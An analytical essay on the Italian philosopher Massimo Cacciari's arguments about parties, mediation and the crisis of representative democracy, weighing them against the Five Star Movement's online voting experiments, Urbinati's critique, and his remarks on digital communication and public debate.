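# Massimo Cacciari on social media, digital communication and the crisis of representative democracy

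## Cacciari and the idea of political representation

Massimo Cacciari (born in Venice in 1944), an Italian philosopher and former politician, has long argued that representative democracy cannot work without organisations between citizens and the state. Parties, unions and associations, in his view, turn what people want into proposals a parliament can decide on. When these organisations decline, elections continue but voters lose their connection to the people they elect. Cacciari links this decline to the way politicians and citizens now communicate, and to financial and technical power that national governments cannot control.

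In *Coincidentia Oppositorum*, a survey of Cacciari's thought written at the University of Padua, Catapano counts him among the prominent names in Italian philosophy. Cacciari taught aesthetics in Venice and later founded the philosophy department at Vita-Salute San Raffaele University in Milan, where he is now emeritus professor. His early essays dealt with "negative thought", a line of writers including Nietzsche and Wittgenstein who, as he reads them, gave up the hope that reason would reconcile society's contradictions in a higher unity. His later books moved closer to politics. *The Withholding Power* (2013 in Italian) is an essay on political theology about the force that, in one of Paul's letters, holds back the end of the world. These works don't offer a theory of parliaments, but a distrust of anyone who announces that a conflict is over seems to carry over from them into his commentary.

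He also has direct experience of representative institutions. He sat in the Chamber of Deputies for the Italian Communist Party from 1976 to 1983, working on its industry committee, and left the party after 1984. He was mayor of Venice from 1993 to 2000 and again from 2005 to 2010. During his first period as mayor he led a short-lived federalist movement in the north-east and, in 1999, won a seat in the European Parliament, which he held for ten months. After stepping down as mayor in 2000, he lost that year's election for president of the Veneto region. He defends political parties and has belonged to five, though two of his changes of party resulted from mergers. He has not belonged to a party since 2009.

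Since leaving office he has appeared regularly in the Italian media. The news site Blitz quotidiano announced his column in the weekly *L'Espresso*, "Parole nel vuoto" ("Words in the void"), in May of what appears to be 2010, a month after he stopped being mayor. He writes editorials for the Turin daily *La Stampa*, gives interviews to *Il Fatto Quotidiano* and is a regular guest on *Otto e mezzo*, Lilli Gruber's evening talk show on La7. The journalist Alessandro Barbano (2021) criticises him for this, describing a thinker who has left the cultural and political bodies in which he grew up and, having lost the recognition they gave him, seeks the media's approval with apocalyptic talk. This does little to answer Cacciari's arguments, since he can be right about parties without belonging to one. It does point out an oddity in his position, because he argues for organised mediation while appearing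 on television as a lone commentator.

### Talks, columns and remarks on air

Cacciari's views on parties and digital communication are scattered over talks, interviews, short articles and broadcast remarks, and he appears not to have written a book on social media. This limits how confidently anyone can attribute a view on these subjects to him.

Cacciari's signed columns are the best evidence because the wording is his own. In interviews, an editor cuts his words and someone else chooses the subject. Television is more limiting still. In September 2026, Gruber asked him about a possible alliance between the prime minister and Roberto Vannacci, a former general on the hard right. He replied that such divisions carry no weight internationally, according to *Massimo Cacciari liquida Roberto Vannacci* (2026), a page on the news aggregator Zazoom. A remark like that responds to the day's news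 and is not a sound basis for a theory of representation.

Reports of Cacciari's talks need even more care. Zazoom's *Cacciari* (2026), which covers a talk he gave in Bergamo in November 2026, reproduces a passage on Machiavelli, who wrote that a ruler must know how to use both the beast and the man. This is then explained "in today's terms" as the need for a ruler to reconcile the drive to innovate with a realistic view of constraints. It is unclear from the wording whether that explanation is Cacciari's or the reporter's.

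Headlines distort Cacciari's views more crudely. In July 2026 he wrote in *La Stampa* that the social-democratic and Christian-popular traditions were in a historic crisis across the West. *Libero*'s headline on the editorial, preserved in Zazoom's *Cacciari seppellisce Schlein e Conte* (2026), described him as burying two opposition leaders. Thousands of people have also shared a text falsely attributed to him.

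The safest views to attribute to him are therefore those that recur in different settings, years apart, such as his insistence on mediation. While he was still mayor, so no later than 2010, he objected to a proposal that Beppino Englaro, a public figure from outside party politics, should lead the Democratic Party in Lombardy. Blitz quotidiano reported him as saying that politics is a *techne*, a craft, that demands a capacity for mediation. He put mediation at the centre of a lecture in 2019. Pace (2026) reports in *Cacciari* that in August 2026 he complained to *Il Fatto Quotidiano* that the Italian centre-left had no programmes at all. He said its parties could manage a page on civil rights, but asked what they thought about tax.

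### Representation, mandate and mediation

In political representation, elected people decide on behalf of citizens and answer to them, but are distinct from them. Storace (2017), in *Democrazia e populismo*, contrasts it with direct democracy, in which citizens make law themselves through referendums, popular bills and petitions. Ancient Athens is the classic example of direct democracy, and Switzerland is a current one.

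A representative may be obliged to do what the voters ask, which lawyers call a binding or imperative mandate, or free to do what seems best for the voters, which they call a free mandate. Most modern constitutions provide for a free mandate. Under Article 67 of the Italian Constitution, every member of Parliament "represents the Nation and exercises his functions without a binding mandate". In practice, a deputy who votes against the party line, or against a promise made to voters, keeps the seat. The party can expel the deputy from its parliamentary group and refuse them a place on its next list, and voters can choose someone else at the next election, but neither can recall the deputy or cancel the vote.

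Under the free mandate, voters can punish their representatives mainly through elections, and Cacciari has doubted that this always works. In his first *L'Espresso* column he attacked the Lega, the northern party that had championed federalism. He wrote that governments that included the Lega had brought no benefit to northern regions and towns, and that this had caused no crisis among its voters.

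Mediation is the work of turning scattered interests and opinions into programmes and decisions. In a dispute over Sunday shopping, for example, supermarket chains want to open every Sunday, while their staff want the day with their families, or at least better pay for working it. Owners of small shops fear losing customers to the chains, and people who work all week want somewhere to buy food on their day off. Many people belong to two of these groups. Parliament can only vote on a text, so someone has to decide beforehand, say, that shops may open on twenty Sundays a year, that staff get a higher rate, and that seaside towns are exempt in summer. A party that hopes for votes from both shop workers and shopkeepers has to strike this bargain among its own supporters first, then defend it to those who got less than they wanted.

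Intermediary bodies, such as parties, unions and trade associations, do this work. In *Partiti politici e disintermediazione*, Luciani (2020), a constitutional lawyer at Rome's La Sapienza university, treats the party as an "intermediate power" between people and state. He adds that "disintermediation", the bypassing of such bodies, is a recent word for a much older concern.

Cacciari has described what happens when demands arrive without this filter. Speaking on Radio 24 after his time as mayor, he said that civil society "invades you" every morning with senseless problems, such as a prostitute on an avenue or the noise from a bar downstairs. He called citizens an army of infants unable to manage for themselves. Blitz quotidiano reported the outburst, in which he also claimed fifteen years in office, though the dates come to about eleven. His contempt is plain, and it is hard to reconcile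 with a defence of democracy. But each complaint he mocked reflected somebody's real interest. The bar's owner and customers had interests too, and no organisation had weighed them against the complainant's before the matter reached the mayor.

### The Gallarate lecture of March 2019

Cacciari's fullest statement on representation comes from "Meaning and crisis of democracy", a lecture he gave on 4 March 2019 at the philosophy festival Filosofarti in Gallarate. Marco Caccianiga and Nicole Erbetti reported it for VareseNews in *Crisi della democrazia e nuove prospettive nella serata Filosofarti con Massimo Cacciari* (2019). They quote him directly on some points but paraphrase his remarks on the mandate and on identity.

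Cacciari started from the word "people". He said the modern people corresponds to neither the Athenian *demos* nor the Roman *populus*. The *populus* was a legal entity that existed beside the senate and in opposition to it, and Romans belonged to it through smaller bodies. Modernity replaced this with an undifferentiated mass. He said the idea of the mass and the modern state together "annulled the political autonomies" of those bodies.

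The French Revolution, which the reporters don't mention, is a good illustration. In 1791 the revolutionaries abolished the guilds and banned workers and employers from forming associations to defend their common interests. In the same year they adopted a constitution under which deputies represented the whole nation and nobody could give them a mandate. The two measures were connected. Under the old monarchy, a deputy to the Estates General had carried written instructions from a particular order in a particular district, and without the orders and guilds there was nobody left to write them.

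"Is the mandate binding?" Cacciari then asked the audience. The question was pointed because the Five Star Movement, which was hostile to the free mandate, was in government at the time. According to the reporters, he answered that a mandate binds only where someone represents a well-defined category. They do not record his reasons, but it is not difficult to supply some. Pharmacists or dockers can meet, agree on what they want from a negotiation, send a delegate and check afterwards whether the delegate obeyed. The voters of a parliamentary constituency cannot do this, because they disagree with one another, they voted in secret and for different reasons, and most of the questions their deputy will face have not yet come up. A delegate with fixed instructions also could not have agreed to the bargain over Sunday shopping, because bargaining means giving up part of what one wants.

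He then turned to the danger that concerned him most, the representative who claims to be identical to the represented. In the full argument below, the first, fourth and fifth steps are reconstructions, and the reporters attribute the others to him.

1. Representation is a relation between people who differ: some decide, and others live with the decision and judge it.
2. Because they differ, the relation works only while the two sides talk to each other. Society has to say what it wants, and the representative has to answer.
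3. A mass cannot hold up its end of that conversation. People need bodies of their own, independent of the political elite, that give their interests a form.
4. A politician who claims to be identical to the people claims that whatever he wants, they want.
5. If that were so, there would be nothing to talk about. A union, a rival party or a parliament that objected would be obstructing the people itself.
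6. The claim therefore attacks both the conversation and the bodies that sustain it. Without unions, professional guilds and parties to filter the interests of the community, democracy "evaporates", and politics turns into direct democracy or autocracy.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step, which is sound within limits. This step also explains why such leaders take defeat badly. If a leader is identical with the people, he or she cannot lose their vote, so a lost election must be fraudulent. But "identical" can mean either being like the people or sharing their will. A nurse who stands for parliament and tells other nurses "I am one of you" is claiming to be like them. That does no harm to mediation, and may even help it if people talk more freely to someone who has worked the same shifts. The argument applies only to leaders who claim to share the people's will.

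This claim also has to fit with what he said about mandates. If a delegate may be bound to a defined category, then something close to identity is acceptable on that scale, and the dockers' delegate may say "what I want is what the dockers want". The problem arises when a part speaks as if it were the whole. Read this way, the two claims support each other and are more clearly aimed at a politician who treats sixty million people as if they were one trade with one demand.

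The sixth step is the weakest. Direct democracy and autocracy are very different outcomes, and Switzerland holds frequent referendums while keeping its parties and parliament. According to the reporters, Cacciari also treats autocracy as another name for "post-democracy". The sociologist Colin Crouch coined that term for a milder condition, in which elections continue but elites take the important decisions elsewhere. It is impossible to tell whether Cacciari or the reporters confused the two.

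Cacciari's argument also faces a historical difficulty. If the modern state dissolved the bodies that once gave the people a shape, then the parties and unions he wants to save came later and grew up inside that same state. Massari (2022), in *Strumenti della democrazia e trasformazioni della rappresentanza*, recalls that in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries observers feared that mass parties organised outside parliament would wreck classical parliamentary government. Those parties became its main instruments, and Massari therefore prefers to speak of "transformations" of representation rather than a crisis. Cacciari can still reply that mass parties at least replaced the old bodies with new ones, and ask what is doing so now. But Massari's example shows that people living through such a change can mistake a new form of mediation for the end of mediation.

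Cacciari saw one possible way out in a reformed European Union that would defend intermediary bodies at national and, above all, European level. He called Europe "a restless island", undecided between championing representative democracy again and giving up on it, and said that elsewhere in the world it had already been abandoned. He pointed his audience to the European elections that May. The reporters do not record him explaining how the EU could revive parties and unions that had lost their members at home.

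## Why he thinks democracy needs parties, and the case for online voting

On 4 June 2018, nine months before he told his Gallarate audience that democracy evaporates without parties and unions, Cacciari explained how they had become so weak. He was speaking at the Santeria Social Club in Milan, and the organisers transcribed the talk as *Quali possibilità per la sinistra* (2018). Three days earlier, the Five Star Movement and the Lega had taken office together after an election that went badly for the centre-left. Cacciari would not blame the defeat on Matteo Renzi, who had led the Democratic Party into it. He said Renzi was a product of the crisis, which he dated to between the 1970s and the 1980s.

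### How the parties lost their base

Cacciari argued that every Western country had run on some version of a social-democratic model since the war, and that in Italy the left had driven it forward. By the 1970s, economists he knew, including Claudio Napoleoni, a lifelong communist, were warning that the welfare state absorbed a growing share of national wealth and that this could not continue. Cacciari put most of the blame on the cost of administration. He thought the model had done all the good it could, rather than failed, and that the time to reform it was then, before the waste had spread everywhere.

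Work was changing in the same years. The left had built its parties and unions around the large factory, where thousands of people did similar jobs for one employer. A metalworker who leaves such a factory, registers for VAT and does the same job from his own workshop pays his own contributions and competes with his former colleagues for orders. He has no employer for a union to bargain with, and a party that relies on the union to learn what workers want no longer hears about him.

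Cacciari recalled that the sociologist Arnaldo Bagnasco had warned the Communists that hundreds of thousands of workers were becoming small businessmen, "exploiters of themselves". For years the left regarded such people as tax dodgers. He said that no left anywhere in the world exists without an organic tie to the unions, and that the left loses its material base once the unions stop representing work as people actually do it. He added that the largest union in the CGIL, Italy's biggest confederation, was now the pensioners' union.

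The third cause he gave was Italy's failure to reform its constitution. Italy has two chambers with equal powers and regions of very unequal size and wealth, and attempts to change this failed in the 1980s and again in the 1990s. This cause matters least to his argument, because he says the crisis struck the whole West, and most Western countries have neither a parliament nor regions like Italy's.

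The left then made matters worse by borrowing other people's ideas. In the 1990s it pursued market liberalism, with Tony Blair as its model. When that model broke down in 2007 and 2008, it adopted the cult of the leader, which Cacciari associated with Silvio Berlusconi, whom the left had been denouncing. It also came to see contempt for party organisation as progressive. Cacciari mimicked people who dismissed parties as needless bureaucracy and called the movement beautiful. He called this attitude cheap Bergsonism, after Henri Bergson, the French philosopher of the vital impulse. He said the left could have organised freelancers and young people in precarious jobs, but that would have taken a new kind of party, and by then everyone was demonising parties.

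### The leader as synthesis

The old parties also had famous leaders, such as the Communist Enrico Berlinguer and the Christian Democrat Aldo Moro, but Cacciari denied that these men had ruled alone. He described the mass parties as large organisations with roots all over the country, whose leadership divided the work by competence. The leader was "the synthesis of all this", he said, and neither Berlinguer nor Moro would have existed without it.

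Cacciari argues that leaders need a party to supply the material for their proposals. Suppose a party secretary has to take a position on pensions. In a party with roots in society, the branches report what members will put up with, the union explains what it would strike over, and an economist in the leadership works out the cost. The secretary then chooses among these and combines them. Cacciari told a questioner that synthesis is impossible without such material, which a leader with no organisation lacks, and that all that remains is sports-bar chatter, dreams and promises. The public can then only applaud. He compared this to Roman armies acclaiming their emperors, and added that very few of those emperors died in bed.

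He also had a practical objection to parties that depend on charismatic leaders, though he had called for great leaders in 2013. Such leaders now last three or four years, he argued, while Europe's problems will last two or three generations, so a party needs a structure that outlives its leaders.

His portrait of the mass parties is flattering. The Communist Party banned organised factions, and its senior members had a large say in who was promoted within the lower ranks. Members could probably pass information up to the leadership more easily than they could express dissent.

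### A party has to remain a part

In the discussion after the talk, Cacciari contrasted a party of members with an "anti-party" that treats participation as a demand from outside. He said non-members might help choose a candidate for public office, but members should set the party's line and elect its secretary. The Democratic Party, however, lets non-members vote for its secretary, and in 2023 Elly Schlein won that open ballot after losing among the members.

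Cacciari rejected the idea that society has become too "liquid" for parties to represent. He said that unemployed young people, freelancers and multinationals still have interests, though these are harder to trace than those of capital and labour used to be. He wanted a party to look for these interests partly through the professions, similar to the link the Christian Democrats once had to farmers through the association Coldiretti.

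The word "party" mattered to Cacciari because it implies representing only a part of society, whereas a movement claims to speak for everyone, an idea he called totalitarian in the literal sense. He later raised much the same objection in Gallarate to the representative who claims to be identical to the people.

A party can also stop being a part by taking over the state. In *L'ultimo eroe*, Bellusci (2019) asked Cacciari whether Max Weber's account of politics still held now that populists were attacking both parties and bureaucracy. Cacciari, who had edited Weber's lecture on politics as a profession, replied that for Weber parties and the democratic state were inseparable, but that a party naturally tends to make itself the state and so ruin democracy. The two therefore had to stay in "balanced tension". Without parties, nobody offers voters a choice of programmes. But a party that has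 merged with the state can appoint the judges and run the broadcasters, so its rivals no longer compete on equal terms. Cacciari was explaining Weber's view here, though he raised no objection to it.

This premise exposes a gap in the Milan talk, where he treated contempt for parties largely as a fashion the left had picked up. Italian parties had also done something close to what Weber feared. They shared out posts in public companies and state television, and from 1992 the investigations known as Tangentopoli revealed how heavily they relied on bribes from public contracts. This gave many Italians better reasons than Bergson for turning against parties, but Cacciari brought up Tangentopoli only to complain that the left had become subservient to the judges.

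If Cacciari's dates are right, the decline began some twenty years before Facebook existed, and social networks have filled a gap they did not create. This is an inference from his account, since he never mentioned social networks in Milan. Giacomini (2022), writing about the Five Star Movement, also puts the crisis of mass parties first, followed by personal parties in the 1990s and then by new organisations prompted by digital technology. Social networks could still have sped up the decline, or made it harder to reverse by giving leaders an easy way to manage without party branches.

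### Casaleggio's case against parliament

The Five Star Movement is a good test of Cacciari's argument because its founders wanted to do without parties and thought the internet would let them. The comedian Beppe Grillo and Gianroberto Casaleggio, an internet consultant, launched it in 2009. In a statement that Blitz Quotidiano quoted, Casaleggio predicted that representative democracy would lose its meaning. He wanted deputies to act as spokespeople whom their constituents could dismiss at any time by local referendum, and he considered leadership foreign to direct democracy. But l'Unità (2013) reported him as saying that the net could equally bring an Orwellian dictatorship in which people think they are free while unknowingly obeying a higher organisation.

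After Casaleggio died in 2016, his son Davide carried on the project and went further. In a 2018 interview with the newspaper *La Verità*, quoted by Blitz Quotidiano in *La "visione" di Casaleggio*, he called the end of representative democracy "inevitable". He argued that the internet gives citizens more democratic and effective ways to take part than any twentieth-century form of government, so they can decide for themselves what they used to delegate. He said Parliament's one remaining task was to make sure that the will of the citizens becomes law, and that in a decade or two it might not be needed even for that.

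Casaleggio had added an argument about cost after the election that March. In *A top leader of Italy's Five Star Movement*, he wrote that the Movement spent about 9 cents on each of its 11 million votes, while the traditional parties spent roughly $8.50 per vote. He concluded that the internet had made those parties "obsolete and uneconomic". But these figures are campaign costs and do not cover mediation, which is what Cacciari thinks parties are for.

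To those who think ordinary people know too little to decide, Casaleggio replied that incompetence is often an excuse for excluding them from decisions that affect them. He thought competent people should ask citizens what goals they want and then propose a way to reach them. This is a fair answer, but it brings back the need for a party. In the dispute over Sunday shopping, nearly everyone would vote for convenient shops, decent pay and time with the family. Somebody still has to work out a compromise between these goals, as party leaders used to do, and citizens voting at the end can only accept or reject it.

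A critic in La Voce di New York similarly argued that July that Casaleggio's theory treats the popular will as already formed and only needing to be collected. People have conflicting interests and doubts, and they need somewhere to argue before they know what they want.

### Who asked the questions on Rousseau

The Movement's voting platform was named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the philosopher of the general will. It was run by the Rousseau Association, whose president was Davide Casaleggio, and not by the party. Registered members used it to choose parliamentary candidates and vote in referendums on the party's decisions. Through a section called Lex Iscritti, they could also propose bills for the Movement's deputies to sponsor, and Casaleggio wrote in 2018 that about twenty had reached parliament. Villaschi (2020) stresses that the system operated entirely inside one party. A vote on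 Rousseau could commit the Movement politically, but under Article 67 it could not legally bind even the Movement's own deputies.

The Movement had far fewer voters on its platform than at the polls. Before the 2018 election, *Presentazione del #NuovoRousseau*, a post on the party's blog, Il Blog delle Stelle, put the number of active participants at over 140,000. The Movement had won 8.7 million votes in 2013, roughly sixty for every participant.

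On 11 February 2021 the Movement's members voted to support a government led by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, but whoever wrote the question had more influence than any of them. The jurist Francesco Pallante (2021), in *«Democrazia diretta»*, quotes the question, which asked whether they agreed to back a government with "a super-Ministry of Ecological Transition" that would defend the Movement's main achievements, together with the other parties that Draghi indicated. A member who liked the ministry but distrusted Draghi had to give a single answer to both. Pallante calls the question blatantly manipulative and sees in it the power that those who control the technology have over those who use it.

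The party soon found that it depended on the platform's owner, the Association, which had promised to remove intermediaries but had become one that the members had not elected. The two fell out, and the party complained in a Facebook post, reported by the Quotidiano di Ragusa, of unacceptable interference in its internal life. Among other things, it could not hold a vote on what to do with 7 million euros that its elected members had given back, even though it had offered to pay for one last ballot.

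By the time Gardels interviewed him in *Platform Vs. Party Politics*, during Draghi's government, Casaleggio had moderated his claims about parliament. He said the Movement had been testing a "hybrid system" in which members discussed bills online for at least two months before passing them to deputies. He still insisted that members rather than parliamentarians should decide on alliances and the nominee for head of government.

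### Pseudo-participation?

When asked in Milan about the risk of an authoritarian turn, Cacciari said he did not expect one, because it would suit nobody. But he could imagine an "authoritarian democracy" with a very strong executive, an empty parliament and constant voting, including daily consultations on the web. He called this "pseudo-participation" and compared it to the Movement's voting procedures, where he thought an ideology of transparency covered hidden mechanisms. His answer was brief, and he neither named Rousseau nor gave an example. The Draghi ballot and the quarrel with the Association, which both came later, could have served as examples.

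Under the former prime minister Giuseppe Conte, the Movement has since moved its ballots to another platform, SkyVote. The closest study of how it now consults its members is de Cindio and Caravita's *Scelte metodologiche e tecnologie digitali nell'analisi di un processo partecipativo* (2026), which examines Nova, the consultation the Movement held in autumn 2024 to decide its own future. Both writers admire the experiment, which gives their criticisms more weight.

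Nova began with an open call, and in less than a month members and sympathisers posted about 8,000 contributions and 15,000 comments. A consultancy sorted these into twenty themes, which closely resembled the sixteen headings on the original form. About fifty contributions raised end-of-life care, for example, but only one vague phrase about it survived. A vote cut the themes to twelve, and 360 people, most of them members picked by lot, discussed these in small groups on Zoom. For eight of the twelve themes, the discussion guide drew on papers that came mostly from the party's internal bodies. The party's National Council then wrote the ballot questions, leaving out the groups' proposal that the party formally commit to making internal decisions this way.

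In November 2024, according to de Cindio and Caravita, 88,933 members could vote, and between 51.5 and 61.5 per cent did. Grillo, the party's guarantor, demanded a second ballot on changes to the party's statute, including to his own role, and turnout rose to 64.9 per cent. Before the voting, the party had removed inactive members, just under 70,000 by the two researchers' estimate, which raised the turnout percentages. On the opening question in each policy area, between 93 and 97 per cent approved the Council's guidelines.

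Cacciari was therefore right that the process is opaque, mainly at the stage where somebody turns thousands of contributions into a few questions. However, "pseudo-participation" is too harsh a term for people who wrote proposals and gave up three weekends to discuss them. The term also fits badly with the Movement's best-known policy. Casaleggio told Gardels that thousands of members had discussed online a basic income for the poorest before deputies took it up. In Milan, Cacciari had dismissed the promise of such an income by tomorrow as a hoax. But he expected salaried work to keep shrinking, and he admitted that the Movement had won on this point, which the left should have developed. By his own account, an anti-party had taken up an interest that the old parties had neglected.

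In 2026 the Movement planned a hundred local meetings for its next programme, giving online discussion a smaller role but keeping an online ballot at the end. Adnkronos' *M5S mobilita la base* (2026) announced a September vote on the proposals that Conte would take to the other centre-left parties. Fewer than half of the 105,000 members took part, according to Zazoom's *Conte incassa il sì sul programma* (2026). Those who voted approved a twenty-point programme, and 91.7 per cent gave Conte a mandate to tell his allies that sending more arms to Ukraine makes peace more distant, as Savonanews' *M5S, la base approva il programma in 20 punti* (2026) reported. In October the Movement also insisted on online voting for the coalition's primaries, although many Democrats opposed it, according to Zazoom's *Primarie altra grana* (2026).

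Conte takes his members' instructions into negotiations where he will probably have to give up some of them, and he does so to win a parliamentary election, which is far from replacing parliament. The Movement now looks much like a party whose members vote online.

### Urbinati's correction

Cacciari and Casaleggio both believe that the organisations between citizens and the state are losing influence, though only Cacciari regrets it. Nadia Urbinati, a political theorist at Columbia University, thinks this is only partly true. In *Relazione al seminario "Democrazia e partiti nell'era della disintermediazione"*, delivered at a seminar in Rome in February 2020, Urbinati (2020) argued that interest groups still mediate, and that they grow stronger as parties weaken. She said there were more than 15,000 lobbies around the European Parliament and asked who really writes the texts that parliaments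 vote on.

The mass party used to give people a way to take part in politics, and it also trained and selected politicians. Parties have not simply dissolved, but in her view they have largely given up the first role and kept the second. Members are left with a vote for a leader, and she compares the Democratic Party to a company whose shareholders elect a chief executive, who then appoints the board.

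Most of this refines Cacciari's view. In Milan, he had asked whether the interests of the multinationals had turned to liquid. Urbinati adds that when parties withdraw, those interests remain, and mediation continues mainly for those who can afford it. In the Sunday shopping dispute, for example, the supermarket chain can hire a lobbyist, while the cashier has only a vote. This is a better argument for parties than the warning that democracy will evaporate, because it identifies who loses when parties withdraw.

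Urbinati is more critical of Cacciari's remedy. In Gallarate he defended unions and guilds alongside parties, and in Milan he wanted a party to build on the professions. Urbinati argues that an interest group serves its own members, and that only a party starts from a view, however partisan, of what would be good for everybody. An association of pharmacists that successfully defends their exclusive right to sell certain medicines is a strong intermediary body, but it does nothing for the people who pay for the medicines. Cacciari conceded that the professional bodies had become narrowly self-protective and said only that they need not be. He did not explain what a party could offer to persuade them to change.

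Urbinati's history of hostility to parties, however, supports Cacciari. She argues that this hostility is as old as modern representative government. In Italy, the writer Guglielmo Giannini was already preaching it in 1945, when he imagined a parliament whose members would be drawn by lot. Yet the mass parties flourished for the next thirty years. Contempt did them little harm while they had branches and the support of unions and farmers' associations, which suggests that Cacciari was right to put the loss of their social base first among the causes of their decline.

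## Social media, television and the forming of public opinion

When parties had branches in most towns, members could go there to hear the party's view of the week's news and argue about it. Most voters now follow politics on television and on their phones. Cacciari dismissed daily consultations on the web as "pseudo-participation", and two years later he made a broader argument about communicating at a distance in "La democrazia in crisi da distanza" ("Democracy in crisis from distance"), which *L'Espresso* published on 28 June 2020, shortly after Italy's first lockdown.

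### Distance and nearness

Riccardo De Benedetti's *Ancora un Cacciari* (2020), a hostile reply in the magazine *Il Covile*, quotes the article's main claims before attacking them. None of the quoted passages names a social network, so they support a view about digital communication in general rather than about Facebook or X.

Cacciari thought it necessary to fight the virus, but he objected to describing and managing the effort as "social distancing". In his view, people had been trying to get rid of distance long before the virus arrived. He wrote that in our age every distance must go, because our anxiety for simultaneity makes any spatial boundary seem intolerable. But "where distance is annulled, nearness is annulled" too, he claimed, and he concluded that the people in the deepest solitude are those who think they communicate perfectly because they no longer need to be physically near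 anyone.

There are at least two possible reasons why losing distance would also mean losing nearness. First, being near to some people means being nearer to them than to others. Someone who answers two hundred messages a day may give her sister's message the same ten seconds as a stranger's. Second, people have to recognise each other as different before they can be close. This takes effort, and people who think communication is already perfect stop making it. The second reason fits better with Cacciari's description, elsewhere in the article, of recognising the other as a task we must face "without ever being able to resolve it".

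It also fits his earlier warning in Gallarate about politicians who claim to be identical to the people, since that claim abolishes the distance between them. A party leader who films himself at breakfast seems close to his followers, but they cannot make him answer them. Campati, writing for the Centro Einaudi in Turin, uses the term "democratic distance" when discussing distrust of mediation, and argues that Covid-19 hastened a critical rereading of the idea.

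Cacciari's claim about solitude covers only people who believe they communicate *perfectly*. A man who rang his mother's care home by video in April 2020 knew that the call was a poor substitute for a visit, and he was probably less lonely with it than without it. The remarks De Benedetti quotes don't indicate how many people confuse a call with a visit.

De Benedetti first asks whether distance, nearness or both have disappeared. Cacciari seems to answer that both have, but he describes the loss of nearness in two ways that don't quite match. In one sentence nearness disappears because distance has been abolished, while in another people give up physical nearness in order to communicate, so its loss comes first. The two accounts can be reconciled if technology first makes physical presence unnecessary and people then lose the closeness that depended on it, though Cacciari would have to say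 that this is what he means.

De Benedetti's second objection is that Cacciari criticises those who resist the global market, such as the supporters of small sovereign states, but says nothing about the market itself, the much greater power they are reacting to. He thinks the market abolished distance, because goods and money circulate best when nothing separates buyers from sellers, and that it also makes people believe they are close to everyone and everything. The order to keep apart in 2020 therefore came to people whom the same system had just been encouraging to take part in the fate of all humanity. Following the anthropologist René Girard, he adds that people forced so close together come to hate each other.

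This may be a fair reading of the article, but it is less fair to Cacciari, who has often complained that financial power escapes national governments. De Benedetti's own position also has a difficulty, since a small state does not bring its citizens closer together by closing its borders. His best point, on which he and Cacciari partly agree, is that if recognising other people is an endless task, it has to involve struggle, with no guarantee of the outcome. Parliaments and parties are places where people can carry on that struggle without violence, which is a better reason to value them than nostalgia for physical presence.

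### Slogans and the permanent campaign

Cacciari's complaints about political communication became more specific before the general election of 25 September 2022. Blitz Quotidiano's *Cacciari sferza i partiti miopi e impotenti* says he attacked a politics that avoids the real problems and relies on short phrases chosen to be memorable or convey an emotion, though much of that wording is the newspaper's. He was blunter when he spoke to the online magazine MOW, calling the campaign an "absolute misery" that lacked ideas and programmes. He said Giorgia Meloni was trying to turn herself into a pro-European while her opponents raised false alarms about fascism. He also thought that Matteo Renzi and Carlo Calenda, who had just formed an alliance, did well to avoid appearing together, because they would win more votes by pretending to be two separate parties.

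Slogans are not new. In 1948, when the mass parties Cacciari admires were growing, a famous piece of Christian Democrat propaganda warned voters that God could see them in the polling booth and Stalin could not. But if Cacciari is right about those parties, they also had programmes and people in every town who could explain them. His complaint makes more sense as one about the lack of such programmes and people than about slogans themselves.

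The permanent campaign helps to explain why compromise might be missing. The American journalist Sidney Blumenthal popularised the term in a 1980 book. It means governing and opposing as if an election were always under way, with each act judged by its immediate effect on opinion. A compromise over Sunday shopping, for example, gives everyone less than they wanted. A minister who announces it at noon can read angry reactions from shopkeepers and cashiers by evening, long before either group has seen how it works. If the minister's standing depends on that evening's reaction, the safest course is to announce something that leaves nobody worse off, or to attack an opponent.

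Social media let politicians see reactions to their statements sooner. Giuseppe Cricenti, Gianpietro Mazzoleni and Alfio Mastropaolo (2021) discussed this in *La politica attraverso i social*, an interview for the legal journal *Giustizia Insieme*. Mazzoleni, a sociologist who taught in Milan, said that leaders rarely hold long conversations with their followers online but gauge their mood from the reactions to each statement. He considers disintermediation the change that most clearly separates today's political communication from earlier forms, because a leader can now reach a large public cheaply without going through newspapers or broadcasters.

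Cacciari does not seem to have blamed this speed for the state of Parliament. In remarks that Blitz Quotidiano reported, he called the 2022 vote the end of a twenty-year decline in which Parliament had shown that it could not form adequate governments by itself. He called the result "surreptitious presidentialism". The decline would therefore have begun around 2002, before any Italian politician had a Twitter account. He asked for critical and self-critical reflection on how things had come to this, and did not want people to treat the question like a football match.

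### Who should be heard

In June 2026 Cacciari took two seemingly conflicting positions on public debate. One concerned the writer Erri De Luca, whom the festival Salerno Letteratura had dropped from its opening lecture over his words on Zionism and Gaza (see also Sciacca, *Il dialogo contro il pensiero unico*, 2026). De Luca replied that the festival had excluded itself from him. The writer Roberto Cotroneo withdrew, saying that a literary festival has no party line (Gazzetta di Salerno, *Caso Erri De Luca, Roberto Cotroneo rinuncia a Salerno Letteratura*, 2026). On 4 June *Il Fatto Quotidiano* published an interview with Cacciari about the case (Rodano, *Non va mai negata la parola a nessuno*, 2026). The headline quotes him as saying that nobody should ever be denied the right to speak, because doing so puts you in the wrong.

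Less than two weeks later, on *Otto e mezzo*, he told Lilli Gruber to stop giving publicity to Roberto Vannacci, who had just founded a party called Futuro Nazionale. Gruber answered that she had never invited Vannacci until he had a party. Cacciari said he hoped it would be the first and last time. Larocca (2026) gives a full account of the exchange in *Vannacci divide lo studio di Otto e mezzo, Cacciari durissimo*.

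Yet earlier in the same discussion he had argued against censorship. He described meeting young people at seminars who were reading Nazi sergeants' memoirs, the Italian esoteric fascist Julius Evola and the Romanian fascist Corneliu Codreanu, and claimed to have talked them out of that "swamp". He said the way to do this was to argue, because ideas you are sure of are stronger. He rejected "patentini", or little licences. According to a headline carried on Zazoom's *Cacciari sbotta con Gruber* (2026), he also threatened to stop publishing with Adelphi if it signed an "antifascist licence".

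Taken literally, "nobody, ever" rules out hoping that a broadcaster will not invite someone again. But a festival that drops a speaker because of his opinions is punishing those opinions, whereas a talk show with three or four guests a night has to leave out almost everyone, and people don't usually call that censorship. Cacciari's stated reason for leaving Vannacci out was that Vannacci did not matter. He treated Marine Le Pen and the second-largest political force in Germany as serious, even though he said Le Pen had said things "a hundred thousand times worse". The two positions are therefore compatible if he means that nobody should lose a platform for their views, but that editors should choose guests by their political weight.

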